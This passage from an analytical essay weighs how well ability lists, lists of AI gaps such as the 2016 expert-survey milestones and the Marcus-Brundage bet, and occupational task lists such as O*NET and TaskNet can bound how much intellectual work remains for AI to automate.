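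But if the output meets the standard, the task is no longer left to automate, regardless of how the system produced the output. The zero for memory storage therefore sets a lower bound on the remaining work only if the workarounds fail on some tasks. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that they do, because long prompts are expensive and fail on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Search tools have limits too. *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* (Reynolds, 2026) cites an evaluation of legal research tools that look up sources. Vendors had advertised these tools as free of invented answers, but the tools gave such answers to more than 17% of queries.

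DeepMind's protocol avoids some of this difficulty by testing a system together with its built-in tools. But a history quiz may then measure only how well the system searches the internet.

### Predicting success on new questions

A good enough list of abilities should predict how an AI system will do on questions it has not yet tried. Zhou and colleagues, including José Hernández-Orallo and another of Tolan's co-authors, built a set of scales called ADeLe to make such predictions. They began with Tolan's abilities, dropped those that do not apply to language models, split some of the others and added five areas of knowledge.

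Each question gets a demand level from 0 to 5 or more on each of 18 scales. For example, a puzzle about where a child will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A language model used written rubrics to assign levels to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, and the researchers checked its ratings against people's.

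They then ran 15 language models on the questions and estimated each model's ability on the same scales from the levels at which it began to fail. A model's result on a question can be predicted by comparing its abilities with the question's demands. In their simplified example, a system has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system should fail because the question demands level 4 on the second scale and the system only reaches 2. An average score can't be used to make this kind of prediction. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 79.8% on a well-known mathematics competition, but that figure gives the same prediction for the easiest question as for the hardest.

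A more accurate method is to train a separate program on the demand levels and the model's past results. Zhou and colleagues found that this program predicted the model's success on individual questions better than programs trained on the text of the questions, and that its advantage was clearest on tasks and benchmarks it had not seen. This is the best evidence that a short list can help predict results on untested items. But beating other predictors is a modest standard, and the new items were still benchmark questions with markable answers, which are much closer to the training data than a week of a policy analyst's work.

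The predictions also rely on more than mental abilities. Two of the 18 scales measure how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. For example, a question that requires ten simple additions to all be right takes no more mathematical ability than a single addition, but it gives a system ten chances to make a mistake. A further scale measures how easy the answer is to guess. A list of only human abilities would omit these three features, but Zhou and colleagues say they account for an important part of how predictable a language model's success is.

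### Abilities that people never lack

Using human ability tests to judge AI relies on patterns that researchers found in people. A test uses a few items to represent a much larger set. This works reasonably well for people because someone who does well on the sample usually does well on the rest, but a machine may not. Reynolds points out that a high score on legal questions is equally consistent with "general legal reasoning" and with "answering questions about a supplied text". A system that can do only the second might fail when a client asks for a memo that depends on finding the current law.

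An AI system can also be strong in one broad ability and weak in another. People who are good at one tend to be good at the others, but GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and none for storing memories. Zhou and colleagues found that a language model's knowledge depended mostly on its size, while models that work through a problem step by step were better at reasoning and social understanding. Developers can therefore improve a model's knowledge without improving its reasoning, or the reverse, even if scores for different abilities tend to rise together from one model to the next.

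A more serious problem is that factor analysis can only find abilities on which people differ. The correlation between two tests is

r = cov(X, Y) / (σ_X σ_Y),

where cov(X, Y) measures how far the two scores vary together and σ is the spread of each. If everyone gets full marks on test X, then σ_X is 0 and the correlation does not exist. Someone designing an intelligence test would drop X anyway, because it cannot tell one person from another. An ability that every working adult has could therefore be essential to every job and still be absent from the model.

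Tolan and colleagues raise a similar worry about descriptions of work, which they suspect leave out skills we take for granted in everyone, such as basic language, a sense of how objects behave, and an understanding that other people act for reasons. An ability list and a task list could then both omit these skills, and comparing the lists would not reveal the omission.

Defenders of ability lists have several replies. The human model has already helped identify a major gap in AI, long-term memory storage, which the model includes because people differ in how well they remember. The lists also go beyond the abilities found through factor analysis. Hendrycks and colleagues include questions that almost any adult can answer, such as whether making a sandwich takes longer than baking bread. Burnell and colleagues also draw on brain imaging and studies of patients, and a patient who has lost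 an ability through injury can reveal one that everyone else has. Tolan and colleagues separated two abilities whenever a natural or artificial system could conceivably master one and fail at the other, whether or not the two go together in people.

Hendrycks and colleagues add that people are the only example of general intelligence we have, so any list has to start from them. They also warn that workarounds can mislead people into thinking AI's abilities are too uneven to understand systematically.

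These replies show that researchers can add a missing ability once they have thought of it, but not that the list is complete. Burnell and colleagues call their list a starting point. They say even a system in the 99th percentile on all ten faculties would need further scrutiny before anyone drew conclusions from that result. They are more confident about what low scores mean, and expect a system with a significant weakness in any faculty to be unable to do some things most people can.

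Lists of mental abilities might miss some of what the policy analyst does in her unlisted hours. When she notices that a minister's request rests on a misunderstanding, she uses knowledge, reasoning and an understanding of other minds, all of which are on the lists. An AI system might pass a test of each ability and still draft exactly what the minister asked for, because the tests do not require it to notice a problem that nobody has pointed out.

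## Lists of what AI still cannot do

Some lists name only the tasks AI cannot do, such as noticing a problem that nobody has pointed out. These lists are short and easy to check, and people made them long before there were AI systems to test.

In the paper that proposed what is now called the Turing test, Turing (1950) listed things that critics said no machine would ever do, even if machines could do everything he had mentioned. These included having a sense of humour, learning from experience, using words properly, doing something really new, and enjoying strawberries and cream. The critics seldom gave reasons. Turing suspected that they were generalising from the machines they had seen, which were ugly, served one narrow purpose each and hardly varied in their behaviour. He compared the critics to English children who decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is therefore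 silly.

He also thought that many of these limits had a single cause, the tiny storage capacity of most machines. Until shortly before he wrote, machines that could store even a thousand digits were rare. If he was right, engineers could remove several items from the list at once by adding storage, so the number of items was a poor guide to the amount of work ahead.

Turing's reply applies to the claim that machines will never do a task, but not to the claim that they can't do it yet. Someone who reports that a particular system failed a particular task last month isn't generalising from old machines. Later lists of gaps are mostly limited to this more modest claim, and some include forecasts of when each gap will close.

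### The 2016 milestones

Grace (2016) asked readers of the AI Impacts blog for concrete tasks that AI could not yet do but might do before it surpassed humans at everything. Beating a top Go player had been a good example until recently. She was preparing a survey of AI researchers and wanted tasks close to existing projects, so that the researchers could think about them clearly. A five-kilometre race between a robot and the best human runner qualified. An interpretive dance-off was less suitable because it needed a broader range of skills. Choosing narrower tasks made the questions easier to answer, but it also biased the list against work that combines many skills, as most jobs do.

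The final list, in AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, had 32 tasks, and each researcher saw four chosen at random. Some estimated the number of years until a task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible, and others estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. "Feasible" meant that one of the best-resourced labs could build AI to do the task in less than a year if it chose to.

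Levermore (2023), at the research organisation Rethink Priorities, checked the forecasts in February 2023, six and a half years after the survey. He allowed a year for labs to do what had become feasible, so he compared public results with the forecasts for five and a half years after the survey. He judged that AI had met 10 of the 32 milestones, and estimated that the researchers had expected about nine.

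| Median forecast in 2016 | Met by February 2023 | Not met |
|---|---|---|
| 5.5 years or less | 4: grouping images of unfamiliar objects, sorting very long lists, answering factual questions, winning at poker | 4: StarCraft, Angry Birds, learning Atari games in 20 minutes, folding laundry |
| 6 to 10 years | 6: rebuilding a scene from video, transcribing speech, writing simple Python programs, answering open-ended questions, answering unsettled questions, explaining game moves | 14, including phone banking, fluent translation and assembling Lego |
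| More than 10 years | 0 | 4: translating a newly discovered language, winning a university mathematics contest, proving publishable theorems, writing a bestseller |

The researchers predicted the total almost correctly, but they were much less accurate about which tasks AI would do. AI had done only four of the eight tasks they thought at least 50% likely, and it did six others years before the median dates they had predicted. They expected a machine to fold laundry as well as a shop employee after 5.5 years and to write simple Python programs after 10, but machines could write the programs first.

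Levermore also calculated the forecasts' Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower is better, and always forecasting 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21. They would have done worse if all their dates had been 1.5 times later (0.27) or 1.5 times sooner (0.29), so they had the general pace about right. But a forecaster who knew that AI would meet ten of the milestones, without knowing which ones, could also have scored 0.21 by giving every milestone a 31% chance.

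That comparison is a little unfair to the researchers, because Levermore rounded most of their probabilities down. When he shuffled their forecasts among the milestones, the score worsened to 0.31. He took this as slight evidence that the researchers knew which areas would progress fastest, but he tried only one shuffle.

Levermore judged the tasks alone, and he gave a 90% interval of 7 to 15 for his count of ten. He changed two verdicts after publishing, which moved the score from 0.19 to 0.21, according to the forum copy of his post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*. He also left out GPT-4, which OpenAI seemed to have finished by then but had not released. Other judges might have counted differently. An earlier post, *Atari early*, treated beating professional testers at all Atari games as already feasible, but Levermore marked that task as unmet.

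Nobody seems to have rescored the full list since 2023, although 28 of the 32 tasks had median dates of ten years or less and so were due by 2026. More recent forecasts have a different record. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, underestimated the AI progress of the previous 18 months the most. He found that AI experts underestimated it less, and that the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

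### Newman's list

The AI Impacts milestones are tasks. Newman, writing for Second Thoughts in 2025, tried to name the missing abilities behind such tasks. He had talked with a group that included a senior employee of an AI lab, an economist and the founder of an AI start-up. They began with things AI would do badly, such as planning a child's summer, which means tracking hundreds of constraints while negotiating with friends' parents and other carers. Six abilities kept coming up:

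- Managing complexity: keeping the details of a large project in mind while planning it and carrying it out.
- Metacognition: noticing when a plan has stopped working, and knowing what one does not know.
- Learning and memory: picking up a new job or a user's preferences, and acting on them as well as if they had been in the training data.
- Use of outside information: finding what matters in e-mails, company files and the internet, and deciding how far to trust it.
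- Judgement: setting priorities, allocating resources and deciding when to push back.
- Creativity and insight: producing new ideas, memorable explanations and stories that aren't trite.

The group broadly agreed that learning and memory would be among the last abilities AI gains and would require significant changes in how AI systems are built. They were less sure about the other abilities. If a model's insights are dull, for example, it may be enough to ask for twenty and have the model choose the best.

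Managing complexity has changed most since then, at least in programming. Epoch AI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, created MirrorCode, a benchmark of programming tasks that take people a long time. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 466* that Anthropic's Opus 4.7 finished one of these tasks in 14 hours, using $251 of computing. Epoch AI and METR think the same task would take a person 2 to 17 weeks. In July 2026, AI systems still could not solve the hardest tasks. Planning a child's summer also differs from most programming projects, because the constraints are spread among several people who may change their minds, rather than recorded in files.

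Newman knew of no benchmark for continuous learning in 2025. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced one in July 2026 called EBR-bench, which tests whether AI systems get better at a complex board game through experience. The first results suggest that they struggle to improve. This fits the group's prediction, and so does the score of zero that Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 for storing new memories. But EBR-bench covers only one game, and a system could fail to improve at it and still learn a customer's preferences from a few e-mails. Researchers also can't yet tell whether learning will be the last ability AI masters, because they have no good way to measure how close it is to mastering some of the other five.

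Burnell and colleagues listed metacognition in March 2026 among the faculties that existing tests cover poorly. Much of the evidence on finding outside information, such as the survey by Bick and colleagues, is about how many workers use AI, not how well it does. A harder part of this task is suspecting that a relevant e-mail exists before anyone has mentioned it, and there seems to be no standard test of that.

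Some experiments test AI systems' judgement in realistic conditions. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* (2026) describes simulated vending machine businesses, an "AI Village" whose AI systems organise live events, and a real café and shop where AI managers deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. It calls these the best attempts so far to measure the gap between clean and messy work. But a café can lose money because of a bad location or a bad decision, and a handful of cafés is too few to tell which of the two was the cause.

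Creativity may be the hardest ability to score. Newman's group knew of no benchmark that required insightful writing, and readers disagree about what counts as insight even in human writing. So we can't tell whether the gap has closed for four of the six abilities.

### The Marcus and Brundage bet

One way to avoid arguing afterwards is to agree on the tasks, the deadline and the judges in advance. On 30 December 2024, Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, did so with money at stake. Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist known for his scepticism about generative AI, and Miles Brundage is a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of these ten tasks by the end of 2027:

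1. Follow a new film and explain its plot and characters.
2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write engaging obituaries and short biographies without inventing facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description.
7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books.
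8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays.
9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries.
10. Turn mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that software can check.

If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to one of his. The bet favours Brundage only if his chance of winning is above 91%. But even if AI does all seven of the other tasks, it must also produce a book, a screenplay or a discovery that the judges place among the best human work for him to win.

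Under the rules, a task counts if AI could do it for about $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's effort, even if nobody has tried. The rules allow some tailoring to each task, but ten completely separate systems would not count. A panel of judges will decide, and may take months.

So there is no official score yet. *2025 in AI predictions* suggested that AI had perhaps passed the novel-reading task by the end of 2025, but had not done four of the ten. A reader objected that Anthropic's Opus 4.5 could probably also do the programming task, since 10,000 lines is not a lot in some languages. The later MirrorCode result makes that more plausible, but completing one long task doesn't show that AI can reliably write bug-free code for someone who can't program.

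Shortly after the two men made the bet, forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning (*Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage*). Only 54 people had taken part, and the figure is too old to be a current forecast.

### Moravec's paradox

Turing's critics misjudged machines because they generalised from the ones they knew. People also misjudge them by assuming that whatever is easy for a person is easy for a computer. Moravec's paradox, named after the roboticist Hans Moravec, is that formal reasoning is comparatively easy for computers, but a small child's perception and movement are hard for them to match. The researchers' 2016 forecast for laundry fits this pattern.

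Moravec's explanation was that natural selection has had longer to improve older skills, so engineers find them harder to reproduce. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, published by Epoch AI, Erdil (2024) argues that a skill's age alone doesn't explain the difficulty, because animals have communicated for a very long time, yet computers exchange information far faster than people do. He adds the condition that doing the task better must have greatly helped an animal to survive and reproduce. Sight and movement meet both conditions. Abstract reasoning fails the first because it is too recent, and communication fails the second because being unusually good at it is of little use to an animal whose neighbours are bad at it.

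Erdil thinks each person must learn these skills because the genome is too small to encode them. He estimates that storing the strengths of the brain's connections would take about 100 terabytes, whereas the human genome holds about 400 megabytes. Genes can therefore specify little more than the brain's general design, its way of learning and some basic instincts. By his estimate, leading AI systems already use at least as much computation as a brain and far more data, so if people still do some things better, the brain must have better methods for learning or doing them.

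Erdil argues that people overlook this because they judge a task's difficulty by how much people differ at it. Mathematics looks hard because one mathematician may be ten times as productive as another, while picking up a cup looks easy because almost everyone can do it. But people may be alike at a skill because evolution has optimised it. He concludes that, for equal training time, AI should automate tasks sooner where the best people are far ahead of the typical person. In December 2024 he expected early progress in the abstract parts of mathematics and research, software engineering, novels, music and digital art, and much of high-level management. He expected AI to take longer to automate the work of plumbers, car mechanics and surgeons.

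MirrorCode fits Erdil's forecast for software, but he calls the whole picture speculative, and the size of the differences between people is an uncertain guide. Even so, it suggests that lists of gaps are likely to leave out abilities everyone has. People readily list Nobel-calibre discoveries, as Marcus did, but may never think to include remembering on Thursday what a colleague asked for on Monday, because every colleague can do it. Factor analysis misses universal abilities for much the same reason.

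### What a shrinking list shows

Progress on a list can be misleading because AI may do a task without gaining the ability the task was supposed to show. Chess once seemed to require strategic thought. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which had 480 custom chips and could only play chess, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Discussing the match in *We're Finding Out What Humans are Bad At*, Newman argues that computers usually overtake people by finding a different way to do something. A mathematician who commented on his list of abilities made a similar point about the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem. A person who proved it would have shown complexity management, judgement, learning and insight, but AI might prove it by something closer to brute force.

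Publishing a list can make it less informative by giving developers a target. According to *Atari early*, the website of an Angry Birds competition for AI cited the AI Impacts survey as a reason to do better. A team that builds a program to win at Angry Birds removes an item from the list, but may have made little progress on planning in general.

In 2016, a reader of Grace's request proposed asking when a single system could do several of the tasks together. The bet's rule against ten separate systems has a similar purpose. Another remedy is to list work that someone needs. In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?*, a researcher tested AI on his own tasks and asked whether he would use the output. He asked for a copy of an interactive website for an economic model, and the copy ran but was full of errors. He gave AI a 10% chance of succeeding on its first try by the end of 2026,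 and 50% by late 2027. If AI produces a website he would use, that piece of work is done, whatever method it used.

The opposite mistake is to redefine an item once AI has done it. Turing noticed that describing how a machine might do one of the supposedly impossible things didn't impress his critics, because they thought the method was "rather base". Newman points out that people still say a chess program isn't "really thinking". Such objections are sometimes reasonable, because the old item was a poor test of what the critics cared about. But if a list maker replaces every completed item with a harder one, the list will stay the same length however much AI improves.

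Marcus's lists show how hard it can be to tell whether a change to a list is a correction or a retreat. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 6/14/22* (2022) reports that he offered Elon Musk a bet in 2022 in which AI had to do at least three of five tasks. Four of the five reappear in the bet with Brundage, which sets a much higher bar by adding the prize-winning books, screenplays and discoveries and requiring eight tasks out of ten. But Brundage agreed to it, and the two men dropped the fifth task, working as a cook, because they chose to exclude physical work. They also softened the mathematics task after a mathematician raised concerns about it.

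AI Impacts mostly avoided the problem by keeping the same list. Its 2023 survey, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), repeated all 32 tasks with only minor changes of wording, whether or not AI had already done them. The expected dates were earlier than in the previous year's survey for 21 tasks and later for 11, and the median date moved about a year earlier on average. A fixed list makes such comparisons possible, but over time it includes more tasks that AI can already do.

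Even an honest count of closed gaps is little help in estimating how much work is left. Suppose the policy analyst lists five things AI cannot do for her, which take up 10% of her week. Since AI fails everything on the list, f is 1, and the formula puts the remaining share between 10% and 100%. If AI later does all five, the range becomes 0% to 90%. The upper bound stays high because she never listed the work AI could already do. If one of the five is learning from experience, which she also uses in the other 90% of her week, AI may have improved far more than the list shows. She would have to test it on that other work to find out.

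## How much of the work a list leaves out

A task list can put an upper bound on the work left to automate only if we know how much of the work it covers. Comparing exposure studies won't show this because most of them, as del Rio-Chanona and colleagues note, take their tasks from O*NET and so share its omissions. O*NET probably leaves out quite a few tasks. *Extracting ONET Features from the NLx Corpus* (Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander, 2025) points out that it relies on small survey samples and is updated infrequently. The obvious way to look for missing tasks is to ask workers again and compare their answers with the list.

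### The TaskNet interviews

For *TaskNet* (2026), Wang, Haupt and colleagues interviewed 132 workers in six occupations about their everyday duties and collected 2,726 reports of tasks. Software put the reports into a standard form and combined them into 202 statements, about 34 per occupation. Another 318 workers then rated how relevant and important the statements were. Analysts at the O*NET Center accepted all 202, but this doesn't mean the public database now includes them, according to Market Business News' *Worker interviews uncover job tasks missing from standard occupation lists*.

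Interviews with workers in six occupations produced 202 task statements, compared with O*NET's 118 entries for the same occupations, according to EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O*NET Database* (2026). Of the 202, 79 had no equivalent in O*NET and another 58 revised an existing entry. AI adoption created or reshaped only five tasks, such as designing prompts, so most of the 79 must have been missing for other reasons.

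O*NET leaves out 79 of 202 tasks (39%), but that doesn't mean it leaves out 39% of the work, because the count treats a task everyone mentions the same as one hardly anyone does. The researchers ran a better test with reports from workers whose interviews had not gone into the new list, TaskNet. O*NET covered 79% of the tasks these workers reported, and TaskNet covered 89%. O*NET missed 21% of the reports, compared with 39% of the tasks, probably because workers mention the missing tasks less often than the listed ones.

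TaskNet may also have more statements than O*NET partly because it divides the same work more finely. TaskNet used AI to process its interviews, and AI can split jobs into smaller pieces than people do. *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams* (2025) reports that a language model did this when it extracted 2.7 million tasks from 283,484 job adverts.

TaskNet also has gaps, since it matched only 75% of O*NET's entries and left about 30 unmatched. Some of those may be obsolete, and others may be so rare that none of the roughly 22 people interviewed in each occupation mentioned them.

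The 89% may also be too high, because the test reports came from the same kind of interview as the list. When the researchers tested against activities in employers' job postings instead, TaskNet covered 72.5% and O*NET 70.2%. On this test, interviewing workers gave almost no advantage, and both lists left out more than a quarter of the advertised activities. Postings are also an imperfect standard, since employers write them to attract applicants and may pad them with phrases such as "work well in a team".

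The new lists raised some estimates of AI exposure and lowered others. If AI always did worse on unlisted work than on listed work, and exposure ratings tracked what AI can do, adding the missing tasks should have lowered every estimate. But the interviews could only add tasks that workers were able to describe, and AI may do better on those than on the tasks they couldn't describe.

Six occupations are also a small sample. The 118 entries are about 0.6% of the 18,838 rows in the version of O*NET's *Task Statements* file that the researchers used. People who agree to an interview may also differ from those who don't. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) found that reweighting a sample of AI platform users to correct for who was in it shrank exposure estimates by 42% to 93%.

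### Counting the tasks that came up once

Testing a list on fresh workers uses up interviews that could have made the list longer. Alan Turing and his colleague I. J. Good devised an alternative that needs only the reports already collected. The estimated chance that the next report will name a new task is the number of tasks reported exactly once divided by the total number of reports. If interviewers have 500 reports and 60 tasks came up once, the chance is about 60/500, or 12%.

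To see why this works, pick one of the 500 reports at random and pretend that it arrived last. It would have been new only if no other report named the same task, which is true of 60 of the 500. In symbols, let N be the number of reports and pᵢ the chance that any one report is about task i. The expected number of tasks that come up exactly once is

Σ N pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(N−1),

where the sum includes tasks that nobody has reported yet. Dividing by N gives

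Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(N−1),

which is the chance that a report names a task missing from the N − 1 reports before it.

The Good-Turing estimate is a share of reports and doesn't show how many tasks are missing. The 12% could come from 120 tasks that each account for 0.1% of reports, or from 1,200 that each account for 0.01%.

The formula also treats each report as a separate random draw, but each worker reports many tasks at once. Nestoriak and Oh (2026), in *Work from Home*, also found meaningful differences in tasks between jobs within the same occupation. Suppose 50 of the 60 one-off tasks came from two policy analysts with unusual jobs. The next interview would probably add very little, but an interview with a third such analyst might add 25 tasks. Testing the list on workers who had no part in making it, as Wang and colleagues did, takes account of this.

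Tidying the reports before counting can also distort the estimate. If all 2,726 of TaskNet's reports belonged to its 202 statements, at most 201 statements could have come up only once, so the formula could give at most 201/2,726, or about 7%. But the list missed 11% of the reports from fresh workers. Combining reports into statements may have discarded many of the one-off tasks that the formula depends on, or the fresh workers may have happened to have more unusual jobs.

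Both the formula and the test on fresh workers also depend on someone deciding whether a report matches an item on the list. Too many reports could be matched to generic items, as happened with the AI chats that Bick and colleagues examined. If the list includes "communicate with colleagues", a classifier might count "persuade two directors to stop arguing about the budget" as covered, though nobody reading the generic item would think to test AI on that.

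### Comparing two lists

Capture-recapture, a method biologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake, can also estimate how many tasks are missing from two lists. Biologists catch some fish, tag them and put them back, then see what share of a later catch has tags. Suppose a survey of policy analysts yields 100 tasks and a separate set of interviews yields 80, with 60 on both lists. The survey list includes 75% of the interview tasks (60 of 80). If it also includes 75% of all tasks, the total is 100/0.75, or about 133. The two lists contain 120 different tasks, so about 13 are on neither.

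In general, if the lists have A and B tasks and share m, the estimated total is

A × B / m.

TaskNet and O*NET are two lists of this kind, but estimating the total number of tasks from their overlap gives contradictory answers. (These estimates are calculated from the published totals and are not results from the paper.) TaskNet matched 75% of O*NET's entries. If it also contains 75% of all tasks, its 202 statements imply a total of about 269, of which nearly 40 are on neither list. But 123 of TaskNet's 202 statements, or 61%, had a counterpart in O*NET. If O*NET contains 61% of all tasks, its 118 entries imply a total of about 194, which is fewer than TaskNet alone contains.

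The answers conflict because the lists don't match one to one. The 123 TaskNet statements correspond to only about 89 O*NET entries, so several statements must often share an entry. Even lists from the same government department can have this problem. *Occupational Uniqueness and Wage Growth* (2026) compares the 2018 edition of O*NET with its 1977 predecessor, and allows one statement in either list to match several in the other. Before making a capture-recapture estimate, someone has to rewrite both lists at the same level of detail, and the result will depend on how they do it.

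A bigger difficulty is that some tasks are easier to notice than others. Suppose a job has 200 tasks, of which 100 are conspicuous and 100 are obscure. Each list has a 90% chance of including any given conspicuous task and a 10% chance of including any given obscure one, and the compilers work independently. On average, each list will have 100 tasks (90 conspicuous and 10 obscure), and the two will share 82 (81 conspicuous and 1 obscure). The formula gives a total of 100 × 100/82, or about 122. The lists contain 118 different tasks between them, so they miss 82 of the 200, but by the formula's estimate they miss only about 4.

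The overlap is high because both compilers found the same conspicuous tasks, so the formula underestimates how much is missing. It can also overestimate this, for example when one list comes from workers and the other from their managers, and each includes tasks that the other group rarely thinks of. But O*NET and TaskNet both rely heavily on workers' own accounts, so they are more likely to miss the same tasks.

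### Work that nobody reports

Neither method can detect a task that no worker ever mentions. The philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that we know more than we can tell, which suggests that much of skilled work is hard to put into words. For example, people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but can't explain how they do it.

People can list a task without being able to explain how they do it. Someone can report that she recognises faces without knowing how, and a policy analyst can write down "judge whether the finance ministry will object to a draft" without knowing how she judges it. But the wording of such an item leaves out most of what the task requires. *Who Counts as Exposed?* (2026) makes a similar point about O*NET, where a task that reads as suitable for AI may in practice depend on physical access, real-time interaction, exact execution or responsibility for serious consequences.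 A tester may therefore give AI an easier version of the task and wrongly record a pass, which makes the upper bound on the remaining work too low even if the list covers everything.

A list is more likely to omit a task when the worker doesn't think of it as one. Before a meeting, the analyst may spend five minutes warning a colleague that one of his figures will cause trouble. If an interviewer asked about her day, she would probably mention the meeting but not the warning, because she had forgotten it or thought of it as a chat. Much of this unreported work is coordination, such as noticing that two teams are doing the same thing or working out who needs to hear about a change.

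The anthropologist Julian Orr studied technicians who repaired Xerox photocopiers. The company gave them written procedures for diagnosing faults, but when a fault baffled them, they often worked it out by telling one another stories about machines they had repaired before. A task list based on the procedures would have left out these conversations, which a manager might have mistaken for a break.

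In a work-to-rule, a form of industrial action, employees do exactly what their contracts and rulebooks require and nothing more, which can slow an organisation down badly. Some of the delay comes from following rules that people normally skip, but some comes from the loss of helpful work that nobody had written down.

These examples show that unlisted coordination exists and can matter a great deal, but not how many hours it takes, which the upper bound requires. They also don't show that AI would be bad at it. An AI system with access to both teams' documents might notice the duplicated work sooner than a person would.

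### From reports to hours

TaskNet's 89% is a share of reports, which could be very different from a share of working time. Suppose the policy analyst reports 20 tasks and a list includes 16 of them, or 80%. If the other four take fifteen minutes a week each, the list covers 97.5% of her 40 hours. If one of those four is instead sitting in on other departments' meetings for ten hours a week, the list covers 73%.

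O*NET's answers about how often workers do each task don't solve the problem, because they leave out how long each task takes. In *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) turned the answers for 12,495 tasks into shares of each occupation's activity, but the listed tasks' shares add up to 100%, so they don't account for unlisted work.

We can still roughly estimate how much the choice of measure matters by treating each coverage figure as if it were a share of time. In the table, we do this for the six occupations and assume, for illustration, that AI fails 20% of the listed work. The upper bound on the work left to automate is then all the work except the listed part that AI passes.

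| Coverage measured against | List | Coverage | Upper bound on the remaining share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' reports | TaskNet | 89% | 29% |
| Workers' reports | O*NET | 79% | 37% |
| Job postings | TaskNet | 72.5% | 42% |
| Job postings | O*NET | 70.2% | 44% |

TaskNet's upper bound rises from 29% to 42% if we measure its coverage against postings instead of workers' reports. Switching from one list to the other makes less difference. Still, if coverage in hours were really that high, all four figures would rule out the claim that most of the work remains.

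An employer could measure the share of working time the list covers more directly by contacting workers at random moments and asking what they are doing, a method industrial engineers call work sampling. Longer tasks are more likely to be under way at a random moment, so the share of moments spent on listed tasks estimates the share of time the list covers. If 340 of 400 moments match, coverage is about 85%, with a margin of error of three or four percentage points, or more if the moments come from only a few workers. A cautious employer would use the low end, about 81%. If the tasks AI cannot do take up a fifth of the listed time, at most about 35% of the work remains, even if AI can do none of the unlisted work.

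Work sampling also records some of the coordination that people forget by the time of an interview. The analyst is unlikely to have forgotten warning her colleague if the message arrives while she is doing it. But she may reply only that she is "talking to Tom", and whoever compares the answers with the list must decide whether that matches a task on it.

So we can know a list's coverage well enough to set a rough upper bound on hours, at least in an occupation where someone has sampled the work and checked the matches carefully. TaskNet has not done this, since it measured reports in six occupations. For intellectual work as a whole, any upper bound based on O*NET still depends on guessing how many hours the database leaves out.

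### Rare tasks

Even a good estimate of hours may miss tasks that matter far more than their hours suggest. Suppose that once every three years an emergency, such as a contaminated water supply, requires the policy analyst to spend a 40-hour week advising ministers. That is 40 hours out of about 6,000, so leaving it off the list would reduce coverage by less than one percentage point and barely change the upper bound. But if AI can't do this work, her employer may have to keep someone who can.

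Such tasks are also the least likely to turn up in a study. A month-long work-sampling exercise has roughly a 1 in 36 chance of including the emergency. Contacting more analysts in the same department that month wouldn't help, because they would all be having an ordinary month too. Interviews can also miss rare tasks. TaskNet collected about 450 reports per occupation. Even if those reports are independent, a task that accounts for one report in a thousand has a 64% chance of not appearing in any of them.

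Researchers sometimes remove rare tasks on purpose. Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025), who asked workers which tasks they wanted AI to take over, kept only the O*NET tasks that people do more than once a month. This and three other filters cut 18,796 task statements to 2,131. Removing rare tasks is reasonable in a study of everyday work, but a list made this way would leave out the analyst's emergency even if O*NET had included it.

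Interviewers can look for rare tasks by asking experienced workers what went wrong in the past ten years, or by reading incident reports. This would probably uncover the contaminated water supply. But it can't show how many other rare tasks there are, because people tend to record the emergencies that somebody handled badly and may not record the ones that a colleague quietly prevented.

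## When a task counts as done by AI

A list could cover every hour of the policy analyst's week and still give the wrong bounds if the testers sorted the tasks badly. In her example, eight of the ten listed tasks, including summarising new legislation, were assumed to be ones AI "can do", but testers use that phrase to mean several different things.

### Four standards

Suppose an AI system summarises the same bill five times and one of the summaries is good. The system can produce an acceptable summary, but an analyst has to read all five to find it, and probably the bill as well. Reliability is a more demanding standard, which requires nearly every attempt to be acceptable.

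A reliable system may still depend on help that workers don't usually get. A tester might give it a bill to summarise, along with the explanatory notes and a brief that says who will read the summary. An analyst doing the same task has to find out for herself that the government amended the bill last night and that her minister cares only about clause 12. Testers can also check whether AI does the task with only the context a worker has, which is usually an inbox, some shared folders and whatever colleagues have mentioned in passing.

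The last standard is whether the person who ordered the work would accept it without corrections. A summary with one wrong date may be 99% right, but someone still has to find the mistake. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) describes a legal test in which any submission with a material factual error, such as an invented citation, scores zero on the main measure.

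A task is fully automated only when AI does it reliably, in its real context, and people accept the work without having to fix it. If any of these is missing, a person has to make up for it. Tests of AI at work rarely check all three.

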